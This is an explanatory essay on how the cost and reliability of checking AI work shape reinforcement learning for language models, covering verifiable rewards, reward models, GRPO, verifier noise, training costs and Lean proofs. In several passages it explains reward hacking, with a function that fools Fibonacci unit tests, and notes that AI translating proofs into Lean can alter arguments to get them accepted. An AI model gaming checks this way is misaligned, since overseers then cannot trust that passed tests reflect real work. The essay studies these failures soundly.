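# The cost of checking AI work across domains, and how it directs reinforcement learning

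## Verification, rewards and reinforcement learning: the basic terms

Verification, or checking, means deciding whether a piece of work is correct or good enough. The time and effort it takes vary widely between fields. A computer can often confirm a formal mathematical proof in moments, while doctors may wait years to learn whether a treatment helps, and may still disagree when the results arrive. This difference matters for artificial intelligence because developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning (RL) to improve large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In RL, the model attempts a task and receives a score, and the training procedure changes the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This requires a very large number of scores, which developers can get easily for proofs and computer programs but only with difficulty for medical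 treatments or economic policies. The difficulty of checking may therefore strongly influence which abilities AI systems gain first.

### From predicting text to earning rewards

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers feed it passages from a huge collection of documents, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). After "the capital of France is", most documents continue with "Paris", so training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make "Paris" slightly more probable there. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar, many facts and some ability to reason. Nobody has to check its predictions, because the document already contains the next token. However, the model learns to match what people wrote, including the many things they got wrong.

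In reinforcement learning, the model learns from a score instead of a document. Suppose the task is to add up all the prime numbers below 20. The model writes out some working and a final answer, and this complete attempt is called a rollout. The reward is the rollout's score, which is 1 if the final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. The verifier is whatever checks the response, in this case a few lines of code that find the final answer and compare it with 77. The example comes from Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training. Its verifier doesn't check the working, so a response with two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as one with no mistakes.

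Lambert summarises the training as a short cycle in which developers sample several answers to each of many questions, adjust the model towards the correct ones, and repeat the process with the same questions, sometimes hundreds or thousands of times. In 2016 the computer scientist Yann LeCun compared intelligence to a cake in which reinforcement learning was only the cherry on top. Lambert judges that it has since become essential to how developers train leading models.

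### Scores from programs and scores from people

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program or a known answer determines the score. The method works for tasks such as the sum of primes and computer code. In Lambert's coding example, the model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number, where each number is the sum of the two before it. The verifier runs the function and checks that it returns 0 for input 0, 1 for input 1, and 55 for input 10. Programmers call each of these checks a unit test. A simple scheme gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes, while others give partial credit based on the share of tests that pass.

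Lambert and his co-authors introduced the term RLVR in their 2024 paper on Tülu 3, an effort to train language models in the open. They had planned to call the method reinforcement learning with ground truth rewards, but "ground truth" suggests a single stored answer, and unit tests can accept a program that nobody has written before. In 2022 and 2023, before the term was introduced, researchers were already rewarding models for reasoning that ended in a correct answer. Lambert credits OpenAI's o1 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 as the first successful deployments of this kind of training.

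Many requests have no such test. If a user asks for an explanation of opportunity cost in economics, a program can count the words in the answer, but it can't check whether the explanation is clear or helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) bases the reward on people's judgments. Usually, people read pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences, and its predictions serve as the reward. If readers tend to favour explanations with an example (an hour of study costs the wages you could have earned in that hour), the reward model will score answers with examples more highly.

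A reward model is trained on a limited set of human judgements and can then cheaply score as many answers as training requires. Its scores are guesses about what a person would prefer, and a person's preference is only indirect evidence that an answer is good. Lambert gives an example from early RLHF systems, where training on human preferences made answers longer on average but only marginally improved how people ranked them. Developers still use both methods, often on the same model.

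### Asymmetry of verification

Some tasks are much easier to check than to do, a property called asymmetry of verification. The standard example is sudoku, a nine-by-nine grid in which every row, column and three-by-three box must contain each digit from 1 to 9 once. Solving a hard one means trying digits and backing up after contradictions. A checker only has to look over nine rows, nine columns and nine boxes and confirm that the printed clues are unchanged, which takes the same small effort however long the puzzle took to solve.

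*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), by the AI researcher Jason Wei, contrasts sudoku, which is easier to check than to solve, with tasks that lack this property. Adding two 900-digit numbers is about as much work to check as to do, since the obvious way to check the total is to add the numbers again. An essay full of factual claims takes longer to check than to write, because a fact-checker may need an afternoon to trace a claim made in one sentence. Wei's most extreme example is a novel diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli". Anyone can propose it in seconds, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years.

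The asymmetry between solving a task and checking the answer can change. An answer key makes a competition mathematics problem trivial to mark, though marking it from scratch is hard. Reading someone else's code for errors is tedious, but a good set of tests does most of the checking in seconds. Wei describes this as front-loading, where somebody does the hard part of the checking once, in advance, and every later check reuses that work.

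*UI-Mate* (2026), on training AI agents to operate software through its graphical interface, describes doing that advance work by hand as expensive, because each task's instruction, starting computer state and reward rule must fit together. The team therefore automated the writing of tasks and required every task's verifier to return 0 on the untouched starting state and 1 on a reference state in which the task is complete. A verifier can meet this minimum condition and still be wrong about everything in between, so a separate stage tests whether it captures what the instruction requires.

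Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, has a formal version of the distinction between solving a problem and checking a solution. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a time bounded by some fixed power of the problem's size, and NP is the class for which it can check a proposed proof of a "yes" that quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the two classes differ, but the question was still open when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on it on 28 November. Five days earlier, Anthropic and OpenAI had each released a proof of an algebraic counterpart, which Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as a warm-up for the original question. The analogy with AI training is loose, because P and NP concern how computing time grows with the size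 of a problem, whereas checking a diet is mostly a matter of waiting to see what happens to the people on it.

### What a check costs

"Cost" covers several things here, and a task can be cheap in one respect and ruinous in another.

The simplest measure of the cost of checking is the price per check, which is the cost of the computing time or wages for one verdict plus a share of the cost of building the verifier. That share shrinks as the verifier is reused. A set of tests that costs $1,000 to write adds ten cents to each of 10,000 checks, or a tenth of a cent to each of a million.

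Delay is the time between an attempt and its verdict. It can matter even when a machine does the checking. In the theorem-proving experiments of *RLVP* (2026), the expensive graphics processors that run the model sat nearly idle while a proof-checking program on ordinary processors verified each step. The remedy there is to run many copies of the checker in parallel. This doesn't help in the same way with a medical trial that follows patients for five years, because a hospital running twenty such trials at once would still wait five years for the first result.

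Checking can also require expertise. Wei points out that any layperson can tell whether a website is working. Only a handful of specialists may be able to tell whether an informal argument in their area of number theory is sound. The need for experts raises the price of checking. It also limits how much work can be checked, and money can't raise that limit quickly because training another specialist takes years.

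Verifiers also make mistakes, and their effect on training depends heavily on whether they are random or exploitable. Suppose a tired grader gives the wrong verdict on 5% of answers, regardless of their content. Over many rollouts, correct answers earn an average reward of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.9, but the reward still favors correct answers, and more rollouts will make up for the noise.

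An exploitable error depends on something the model can do. For example, a function that returns 55 when the input is 10, and otherwise returns its input, passes all three of Lambert's Fibonacci tests, even though it gives 2 for input 2, where the right value is 1. This is a false pass, meaning bad work that a verifier accepts, and the tests accept this function every time. More rollouts make the problem worse, because once the model finds the trick, training makes the trick more likely. Reward hacking is earning a high reward in this way, without doing what the reward was meant to measure. An error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading, because the tests would have looked perfect if no attempt in the trial batch had used the trick.

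Many practical checks, by design, can pass wrong answers. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) deals with checks that can expose some bad answers but cannot certify good ones. Examples include public unit tests and rules about the format of an answer. Similarly, checking only the last digit of a 900-digit sum can show that the total is wrong, but a correct last digit is almost no evidence that the other digits are right.

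The remaining part of the cost is disagreement about what counts as good. Ten graders can average out one another's slips, but if they want different things from a poem, the average only records the taste of the group. Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, gives this a mathematical form. Let H(Y) be the uncertainty about the desired output before anyone sees the request, and I(X;Y) the part of that uncertainty which the request removes. The ratio R* = I(X;Y)/H(Y) is then a ceiling on how reliable any model can be at the task. Whatever is missing splits into two gaps:

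1 − R* = δ<sub>r</sub> + δ<sub>u</sub>

More information would close the gap δ<sub>r</sub>, but nothing can close δ<sub>u</sub>, because it comes from subjective matters that have no settled value. Majumdar calls a task fully verifiable when both gaps are zero, as with formal proofs, arithmetic and fully specified code. A task is "ideally verifiable" when only δ<sub>r</sub> is above zero, as with medical diagnosis, where further tests could settle the answer. Creative writing and open-ended advice count as unverifiable because their δ<sub>u</sub> is above zero.

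The scheme helps separate disagreement from ignorance, but it measures only whether a right answer exists, not how hard it is to find. A diagnosis that only an autopsy could confirm would still be ideally verifiable, though that would help little in training a model on it.

### Verifier's law

In the same July 2025 post, Wei turned the asymmetry into a prediction, which he named verifier's law. The ease of training AI to do a task, he wrote, is "proportional to how verifiable the task is", and AI will solve every task that is both possible to solve and easy to verify. He spelled out "verifiable" as five conditions:

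1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast: a check takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable: many checks can run at the same time.
4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution as closely as possible.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

One of Wei's examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of side 1, meets all five conditions. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that proposes candidate solutions and tests them automatically, has worked on this problem. Everyone agrees that a smaller hexagon is better. A computer can measure a candidate almost instantly and can measure thousands at once. The measurement is exact and ranks the candidates. Wei expected AI to solve any solvable problem of this type within a few years. Sudoku and most tests of AI ability don't meet the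 last condition, because each answer is either right or wrong, but Wei argues that averaging over many questions still gives a graded score.

His list only partly matches the costs above. "Low noise" covers both random and exploitable errors, although training copes fairly well with random errors and pushes the model towards exploitable ones. Expertise is included only indirectly, in that a check that needs a rare specialist will be neither fast nor scalable. Continuous reward has less to do with cost than with how much a single check reveals. A similar claim by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, which Willison (2025) reproduced that November, includes a requirement missing from Wei's list: the environment has to be resettable, so that the model can start a new attempt. A chess program can set up the board again, but a central bank that has raised interest rates can't go back and try the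 same month without the rise.

Wei attributes the law to speed of iteration. When checks are fast, plentiful and accurate, a model can make many small corrections, each carrying a lot of information. That mechanism is plausible, but "law" is a strong word for the claim. "Proportional" implies a measurement that nobody has made, and limiting the claim to tasks that are "possible to solve" makes its bolder half hard to refute, since anyone can say that a task AI has failed at wasn't possible yet. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests of ability) that researchers have proposed, and that nearly all the popular ones are easy to check. He also remarks that a hard-to-check benchmark would have difficulty becoming popular, which weakens the evidence considerably because it leaves few such benchmarks for comparison. A fairer test would compare AI's progress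 on easy-to-check and hard-to-check tasks that are similarly difficult for people.

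## How a check becomes a gain in ability, and what it costs

Wei argued that verifier's law holds because fast, plentiful checks let a model make many small corrections. One of the most widely used procedures for turning checks into corrections is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The paper DeepSeekMath introduced GRPO, according to Lambert, and DeepSeek later used it to train R1. The verifier only has to give each answer a score.

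### One step of training

The model writes several answers to the same question, and the verifier scores each one. GRPO then converts every score into an advantage, which measures how well the answer did compared with the others in its group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the group's rewards are. An update to the model's internal numbers then makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A larger advantage produces a larger change.

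Suppose the model makes eight attempts at the sum of the primes below 20, and two give the correct answer, 77. The rewards are two 1s and six 0s, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The update therefore pushes the model strongly towards each correct attempt and more weakly away from each wrong one.

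Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so if an attempt contains nine sound lines and one wrong one, the update discourages all ten. The probability of the sound lines recovers only because they also appear in attempts that pass, which is one reason the method needs so many attempts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two restraints on the update: a limit on how much a single update can gain by changing an answer's probability, and a penalty that grows as the model drifts away from a reference copy of itself.

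An older method, proximal policy optimization, typically trains a second network to estimate how well an answer should do. GRPO saves computation by using the group's average instead. But Lambert points out that developers often run GRPO with far more samples per question, because the advantage depends entirely on how an answer compares with the rest of its group. Each extra sample needs another check, so GRPO is worthwhile only where checks are cheap.

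If all eight answers pass or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the group. *DAPO* (2025), which describes an open-source system for this kind of training, found that as the model improved, it answered more questions correctly on every attempt, leaving fewer useful questions in each batch. The system therefore discards groups with uniform results and keeps sampling until the batch contains only questions with mixed results. The discarded groups still have to be checked, because the results determine which groups to discard.

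Dividing by the standard deviation also gives unusually heavy weight to questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always gets right. A lone success among eight attempts has an advantage of +2.65, whereas each success has an advantage of only +1 when half the attempts pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, mentions a variant called Dr. GRPO that omits the division.

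### Random mistakes by the verifier

Let t be the true-pass rate, meaning the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the false-pass rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts. If the model's real success rate is p, its expected reward is

tp + f(1 − p) = f + (t − f)p

Subtracting the group mean removes the constant f and leaves the signal from real success, multiplied by (t − f). A verifier that accepts 90% of correct answers (t = 0.9) and 20% of wrong ones (f = 0.2) preserves 70% of the original signal.

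Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this means for GRPO. When t is larger than f, correct answers become more common and the errors mostly slow learning down. When the two are equal, the model learns nothing, and when f is larger, training makes it worse. They tested this by adding artificial errors to the rewards of a small model learning to write Python, and the model went from improving to declining at the predicted point.

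Dividing by the standard deviation makes false passes much more damaging than false fails on hard questions. In Rad and colleagues' equations, the average advantage of correct answers exceeds that of wrong ones by (t − f)/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards the verifier gives. Take a question that the model gets right 1% of the time. With a perfect verifier, the gap is about 10. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers, there are about ten false passes for every real one, and the gap drops to 2.9. If it instead rejects 10% of correct answers, the gap only drops to 9.5, even though t − f is 0.9 in both cases.

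Rad and colleagues' experiments are consistent with this. According to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored 20.8 with clean rewards. With (t − f) held at 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes.

Some models tolerate a lot of random error. In one experiment covered by the review, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when the rewards were clean. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when only 30% were reversed, though the formula predicts at worst slow learning at that level. The formula is therefore a better guide to the direction of training than to the result for a particular model.

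It also assumes that the verifier's chance of error depends only on whether the answer is right, not on how the model produced it. Exploitable errors, such as the one in the Fibonacci tests, break this assumption. In the controlled experiments of *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), a verifier that consistently misjudged answers with a certain feature delayed training, halted it early or ruined it, depending on the type of error.

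### The bill for a training run

A moderately large run might have 1,000 steps, with 128 questions in each step and 16 answers to each question. That makes 1,000 × 128 × 16 = 2,048,000 checks. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained purely by reinforcement learning, for 10,400 steps with 32 questions in each step and 16 answers to each question, or about 5.3 million checks. The table multiplies both totals by three illustrative prices. The lowest might pay for a moment of processor time, the middle one for a short verdict from a model judge (a language model that grades another model's work), and the highest for a specialist's attention.

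| Illustrative price per check | 2,048,000 checks | 5,324,800 checks |
|---|---|---|
| $0.0001 | $205 | $532 |
| $0.01 | $20,480 | $53,248 |
| $50 | $102 million | $266 million |

Whether a check is expensive also depends on what the attempt costs. If computing costs 10 cents per answer (again an illustrative figure), writing all the answers in the smaller run costs about $205,000. Checking them at a cent each adds a tenth to that, while checking them at $50 each costs 500 times as much as writing them. If $50 buys an hour of a specialist's time, those checks would also take about a thousand working years.

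A reward model can reduce this cost. Suppose a developer buys 50,000 human judgements at $50 each, for $2.5 million, and trains a reward model on them. If that model then scores all 2,048,000 answers, the human labour costs $1.22 per score, plus a little for computing, and the labour cost per score falls with each further answer. For R1, DeepSeek trained one reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of answers and another for safety on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. It cut the cost of the helpfulness data further by having an earlier DeepSeek model compare each pair four times, instead of people.

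The drawback of spreading the labels this thinly is that they describe answers from before training, and the model's answers change as it trains. Gupta and Joshi cite a reward model for reasoning steps that lost accuracy as training went on. R1's developers used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage, because they had found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

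Delay is harder to reduce by spending more money. Checks within a step can run in parallel, but the steps must run in sequence, because each new batch of answers comes from the model that the previous update produced. Over 1,000 steps, a one-second check adds about 17 minutes to training, and a one-week check adds about 19 years.

Developers can use one batch of answers for several updates. R1-Zero's training split each batch of 8,192 answers among 16 updates, so its 10,400 steps needed only 650 rounds of answers. If each round had meant a week's wait, training would still have taken more than twelve years. Reusing old answers for much longer is risky. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, describes reinforcement learning on language models as extremely sensitive to stale answers, with even moderate staleness causing plateaus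 or instability. It also reports strong gains from as few as ten steps, which makes a short run with slow or costly checks more plausible. Ten steps of 32 questions, with eight answers each, need 2,560 checks, or $128,000 at $50 per check.

### How much a pass or fail conveys

Information theory measures what a model can learn from one verdict. A bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the model passes with probability p, a pass or fail conveys on average at most

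H(p) = −p log<sub>2</sub> p − (1 − p) log<sub>2</sub>(1 − p) bits

A pass/fail check provides an average of 1 bit of information when the model succeeds half the time. At a success rate of 1%, it provides only about 0.08 bits, because failure is nearly certain in advance. In GRPO, about 85% of groups of 16 would contain no correct answer at that success rate, and so produce no update. If each check cost $50, a developer would spend about $5,400 on checks for each group that produced an update.

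In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, compared this with ordinary training on text. Text gives the right answer, not just a verdict on a guess, so it can convey −log<sub>2</sub> p bits, where p is the model's chance of guessing right. At 1% that is 6.6 bits, about 80 times as much as the verdict. Patel then argued that reinforcement learning compares even worse over a whole training run. If raising the success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 takes about as much computing as raising it from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, most of the computing is done while verdicts convey almost nothing. Reinforcement learning becomes competitive only once the model is already fairly good, so developers have to choose problems that are neither too hard nor too easy and make them harder as the model improves.

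The length of the attempts makes the ratio even more lopsided. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, estimates in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that a model gains around 3 bits per token through most of its training on text. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens, or more than a million on a long task, before it receives a single bit. Ord concludes that the switch to reinforcement learning cut the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. He cites the software entrepreneur Steve Newman, who points out that a model practising on month-long projects would gain only one bit a month.

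These figures are ceilings on what a model could learn, as Ord acknowledges, and they treat all bits as equally useful. Partial credit can convey more than one bit. A verdict on the task is also more useful to a developer than the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board, and Patel concedes much the same point. R1-Zero's training suggests how much the usefulness of each bit matters. Its 5.3 million verdicts on correctness held at most one bit each, or about two-thirds of a megabyte in total. Over that training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

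*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues, in reply to Ord and Patel, that most of the information in text is irrelevant to the task and so acts as noise, while a verdict is entirely about success. Its best evidence is that training a model further on its own successful answers, token by token, works less well than reinforcement learning, although it supplies far more bits. It also argues, as Patel does, that the method depends on a strong starting model, because a few relevant bits can improve a skill the model nearly has but can't teach it a language from scratch.

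Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* separately estimates the returns to scale from OpenAI's published results. It finds that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computing to match the gain from 100 times more computing at the time of answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data behind the estimate are thin and that the cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly. The bit counts alone would not explain such a result, because a fixed handicap multiplies the computing needed for every gain by the same factor and doesn't make later gains harder to obtain than earlier ones.

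### New abilities or more reliable old ones

If a model never succeeds at a task, training has no successful attempts to reinforce. Rad and colleagues conclude from their equations that RLVR can strengthen lines of reasoning the model already has but can't reliably extend the model's ability to problems where its success rate starts at zero.

Some researchers hold the stronger view that training only increases how often a model produces correct answers it could already find. Their evidence uses pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. Yue and co-workers found in 2025 that trained models beat the original models on a single attempt, but the original models caught up and then overtook them as K grew.

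Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this measure overstates the original models' ability in mathematics. The answer to an AIME problem is a single number, so a model with hundreds of attempts can reach it through faulty working. The team counted a success only if another language model judged the working correct too. By this stricter count, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME papers at every K up to 1,024. On easier problem sets there was little difference. In programming, where a lucky guess rarely runs correctly, trained models led on most versions of a standard test even by the ordinary measure. The programming result is more persuasive because it doesn't rely on a model judge, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that training never adds anything.

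Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding the final answer can improve the reasoning before it. If sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and faulty reasoning 20% of the time, sound reasoning has the higher average advantage across many groups, so it becomes more common. This depends on the original model reasoning soundly at least some of the time, and on sound reasoning producing more right answers.

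### Attempts that can be repeated

In June 2026, Patel argued in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* that being easy to check is not enough for rapid progress on a task. The example is computer use, in which an AI agent operates ordinary websites and applications as a person would. The results are often easy to check, since an item either was or wasn't ordered, yet Patel judged progress to be much slower than in coding or mathematics. Patel's explanation is that a task must also be "grindable", meaning that many attempts can run in parallel, each from an identical starting point.

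Coding meets this condition. A developer can copy a software project a thousand times and set a thousand agents to add the same missing feature. Amazon would detect and block a thousand agents practising the same checkout on its website. Karpathy's condition that an environment be resettable covers part of this, but Patel's also requires that many copies can run at once.

In GRPO, an advantage is meaningful only if the answers in a group faced the same problem from identical starting points. Suppose two agents follow exactly the same steps to buy the last kettle in a shop. The first to arrive succeeds and the other finds the kettle sold out, so the update would both encourage and discourage the same behaviour. Such accidents average out over enough attempts, but they are especially harmful to a method that already learns so little from each attempt.

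Patel mentions other possible causes. Models see much less high-quality visual material than text in early training, and an hour of video takes up about as much of a model's working memory as a million tokens of text. Nobody has separated these causes from the lack of repeatable practice, so the slow progress is weak evidence for Patel's explanation. A more direct test would be to train agents on copied applications without first giving them more visual data.

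Researchers were already building such copies when Patel's essay appeared. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published a month earlier, also describes a bottleneck in extending RLVR to computer use. Wang's slides list 98 mock applications that developers can set to a chosen starting state and run in many isolated instances. Patel expects this approach to work, and thinks computer use will advance quickly once AI systems can build accurate copies themselves, because building them currently takes a great deal of human labour.

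Rodriguez (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Good Environment*, agrees with Patel and adds that ease of checking is one of several properties a good training domain needs. According to Rodriguez, mathematics, code and board games have all of these properties, while computer use and robotics are strong on one or two and weak on the rest.

How slow progress in computer use has been depends on the test. In 2025 the essay *Computer Use* put agents at around 30–60% on benchmarks such as OSWorld, which tests them on tasks in common desktop applications. By June 2026, Yu (2026) reported a high score of 83% on the original OSWorld. That is a large gain in about a year, but the tasks are short, and Epoch AI notes that agents can complete many of them with little or no use of a graphical interface. The test's instructions have also changed, which makes scores from different dates hard to compare. On OSWorld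 2.0, where a task takes hours and about 318 steps instead of about 30, Yu reports a score of 21%. Agents have improved quickly on short tasks but remain poor at long ones, so Patel's description fits the long tasks better.

Copying software won't help with Patel's harder cases, such as building a business, winning a court case or getting a candidate elected. The result may take months or years, and nobody can rerun the same election a thousand times with small changes to find out which decision mattered. AI companies are betting that skills practised in repeatable settings will carry over to such work. Patel regards whether they will as an open question.

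Patel proposes that models instead learn from the work they do for users. In on-policy self-distillation, a model that has spent a long session on a job acts as the teacher, and the original model is trained to make the same predictions without having seen the session. This gives a signal at every token without requiring a verdict on the outcome, but it depends on the model having drawn the right lessons from the session. In Patel's sketch of how this might work by the end of 2027, a user gives the AI a thumbs up or down after a week of work, and only a thumbs up leads to training. The user would still be the verifier, checking once a week, and might approve work whose faults appear only later.

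## Where checking is cheap: proofs, tested code and known answers

Much of mathematics and programming avoids these delays, because a computer can judge an attempt within seconds or minutes and then start another at the same problem. In *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability*, Giannone, Eyceoz and colleagues (2026) write that exact checks that take little computation, such as comparing answers or running unit tests, made reinforcement learning possible at scale in these fields. However, each of these checks examines only part of the work.

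### Matching a known answer

The easiest check is to compare the model's final answer with a known answer, such as 77 for the sum of the primes below 20. The model is usually told to put its answer in a marked place so that a program can find it. If the answer is a formula, the program may have to do some algebra. To compare (x + 1)² with x² + 2x + 1, it can subtract one from the other and check whether the result simplifies to zero.

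Comparing an answer with a known one takes a tiny fraction of a second, so most of the effort goes into collecting problems with reliable answers. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) trained a small model on several subjects. Its 400 steps of mathematics training, with 16 answers to each of 128 questions per step, used 4,782 hours of graphics-processor time, or about 21 seconds per answer for writing it, checking it and updating the model. The figure for programming was 28 seconds. Answer length and the time needed to compute rewards both contributed to such differences, so checking accounts for only part of either figure.

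Parsing an answer is often harder than judging whether it is correct. A program that checks for "1000" may reject "1,000" or "x = 1000", and "(2, 5)" can mean a point or the interval between 2 and 5. Giannone and colleagues describe such parsers as fragile. A more lenient program that accepts any response containing 77 will also accept a list of every number from 1 to 100. The strict program is usually safer for training, because accepting wrong answers does more damage on hard questions than rejecting right ones, and a model can learn to write answers in the accepted form. However, some of the model's apparent improvement in mathematics may then come from better formatting.

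The bigger weakness is that the program doesn't check the working. For example, a language model might solve a symmetrical problem by setting all the numbers equal, without proving that this gives the best solution. If the question asks for the smallest possible sum of three positive numbers whose product is 1, this shortcut gives 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, which is correct. But if it asks for the largest possible sum of the squares of three non-negative numbers that add up to 3, the shortcut also gives 3, whereas 3, 0 and 0 give 9.

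Training rewards the shortcut on the first question and penalises it on the second, so the mix of questions influences how much the model relies on the shortcut. For this reason, Wen and colleagues used a second model to read the working. Some problems, such as proving that there are infinitely many primes, have no final answer to match.

### Checking every step with Lean

A formal proof spells out an argument in enough detail for a computer to check every step against the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular system among mathematicians for writing such proofs. A Lean file contains a theorem's statement and its proof, and Lean either accepts the proof or reports an error.

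In Lean, a small program called the kernel decides whether a proof is valid. Lean represents a proof as an expression built from definitions, axioms and earlier theorems, and the kernel checks that these pieces fit together. Suppose Lean's library contains the theorem that the square of any even number is even. A proof that 6² is even can apply this theorem to 6, but it must also supply a proof that 6 is even. The kernel checks that the supplied piece proves "6 is even" and not, say, "8 is even", and that the theorem then gives the desired conclusion. A long proof requires an enormous number of these checks, and the kernel rejects the proof if any check fails.

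*What is the kernel?* explains that the kernel checks the finished proof, however it was found, so a person or an AI can search for one using complicated programs that may have bugs. The kernel is also small enough for other programmers to write independent versions.

These checks take very little computing time. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has about 2.5 million lines and nearly 300,000 theorems that new proofs can cite. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that one of the newer kernels checks the entire library in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. That is less than three milliseconds of processor time per theorem.

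Writing a formal proof used to take far more work than checking it. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took roughly 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof was an early demonstration of what reinforcement learning could do with this kind of check. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, and AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one. One part of the system suggested steps, and a search procedure explored combinations of them. When Lean accepted a proof, training made the successful steps more likely, which helped AlphaProof solve harder problems in later rounds. Even a mistranslated problem could be useful practice, because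 it was still a definite statement to prove or disprove.

People translated the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof solved three of them. It continued training during the contest on its own variations of the problems. A separate geometry system solved a fourth, bringing the combined score to the silver-medal standard. The Peterman Post's *Creator of Lean* compares Lean to the scaffolding for a game that AI could play.

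### Whether the statement is the intended one

The kernel can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement is the intended theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. In the post's Lean version, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ for any natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. Lean accepts this statement as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The real theorem requires a, b and c to be positive.

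That mistake does limited harm, because nobody can prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is worse. If the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem also required a to be less than 0, no natural number would qualify, and a trivial proof would pass. During training, the first mistake mostly wastes attempts, while the second gives full reward to trivial proofs.

Catching these mistakes can take a lot of expert reading. An AI system from the company Axiom has proved a formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. The statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the classification. Buzzard thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that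 it has been proved, since a badly wrong version would probably be false.

Sometimes the code proves a different theorem from the one the paper announces. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. By Buzzard's count, the code for about 38 of those 290 didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never said it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is the paper's Corollary 5.4.

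A written proof can also differ from its Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, note that an AI translating an argument into Lean can change the argument to get it accepted. They found such a mismatch in OpenAI's September proof about the equations of fluid flow. If the formal statement is right, the theorem is still proved, but the Lean check doesn't show that the written argument is correct.

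### The Riemann hypothesis

The most demanding use of Lean so far is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and released it on 20 November 2026 as 17 million lines of Lean. There was no readable paper because, Alpöge explained, written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

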